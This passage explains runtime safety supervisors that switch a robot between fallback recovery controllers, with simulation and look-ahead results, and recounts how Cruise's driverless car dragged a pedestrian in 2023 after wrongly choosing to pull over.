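During a recovery, the supervisor may switch to a faster recovery controller if that one can also recover from the predicted state. It never switches to a slower one, so it can't switch back and forth. It returns control to the unverified controller once the robot is inside the small region around the path.

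The researchers chose a slow controller, which can recover from more states, and a fast one. They simulated 1,000 runs for each arrangement and reversed the unverified controller's steering for three seconds in every run:

| Recovery controllers | Mean distance from path when the supervisor took over | Mean recovery time | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 0.41 m | 2.8 s | 0.98 m |
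| Fast only | 0.39 m | 2.3 s | 0.96 m |
| Both | 0.44 m | 2.5 s | 0.97 m |

With both available, the supervisor could wait until the robot was a few centimetres farther from its path, which was a small gain. The robot stayed within one metre in every run, although the supervisor looked ahead only one control cycle, or 0.05 seconds.

The real robot needed a much longer look-ahead. These are the totals for all three arrangements on circular paths:

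| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The simulation used the same equations of motion as the proof, which leave out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. A longer look-ahead compensates by making the supervisor intervene earlier. Jäger and colleagues chose 0.75 seconds by experiment, so no theorem guarantees that it is enough. If the 70 interventions were independent, zero violations would put the true violation rate below about 4% with 95% confidence. The researchers want to include the missing effects in the computation, which would replace this tuning with a proof.

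All three violations with a 0.5-second look-ahead occurred when both controllers were available and the supervisor switched directly to the fast one. With only one controller available, the robot had no violations in 86 interventions at the same look-ahead, so an extra fallback can add a new way to fail.

In the final test, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban track three times. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the supervisor took over briefly about once per run, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The supervisor's decisions were fast enough, taking at most 4.1 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control cycle in the tests on circular paths.

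### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

A fallback action that keeps the vehicle moving can also do harm if the vehicle chooses it at the wrong time. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her, at about 30 kilometres per hour. To avoid her, it would have had to start braking just as she landed in its lane. In an analysis included in Cruise's investigation report (Cruise, 2024), the engineering firm Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

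The car stopped less than two seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. Its software had lost track of her position and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected its position as a place to stop. The car then dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

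The software never recognised that she was under the car. It stopped because one rear wheel had turned differently from the others, which it treated as a fault. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise filed a recall with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, on 7 November 2023. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* describes the defect as pulling over after a collision when the car should have stayed still.

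Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions because it clears the road. A proof that it is safe would need the condition that nobody is under the car or touching it, and Cruise's software had no reliable way to check this. A supervisor with several fallback actions needs such a condition for each, and a default for when it can't confirm any of them. After an impact with an unknown object, the default should usually be to stay put, but on a railway crossing that could be the most dangerous choice.
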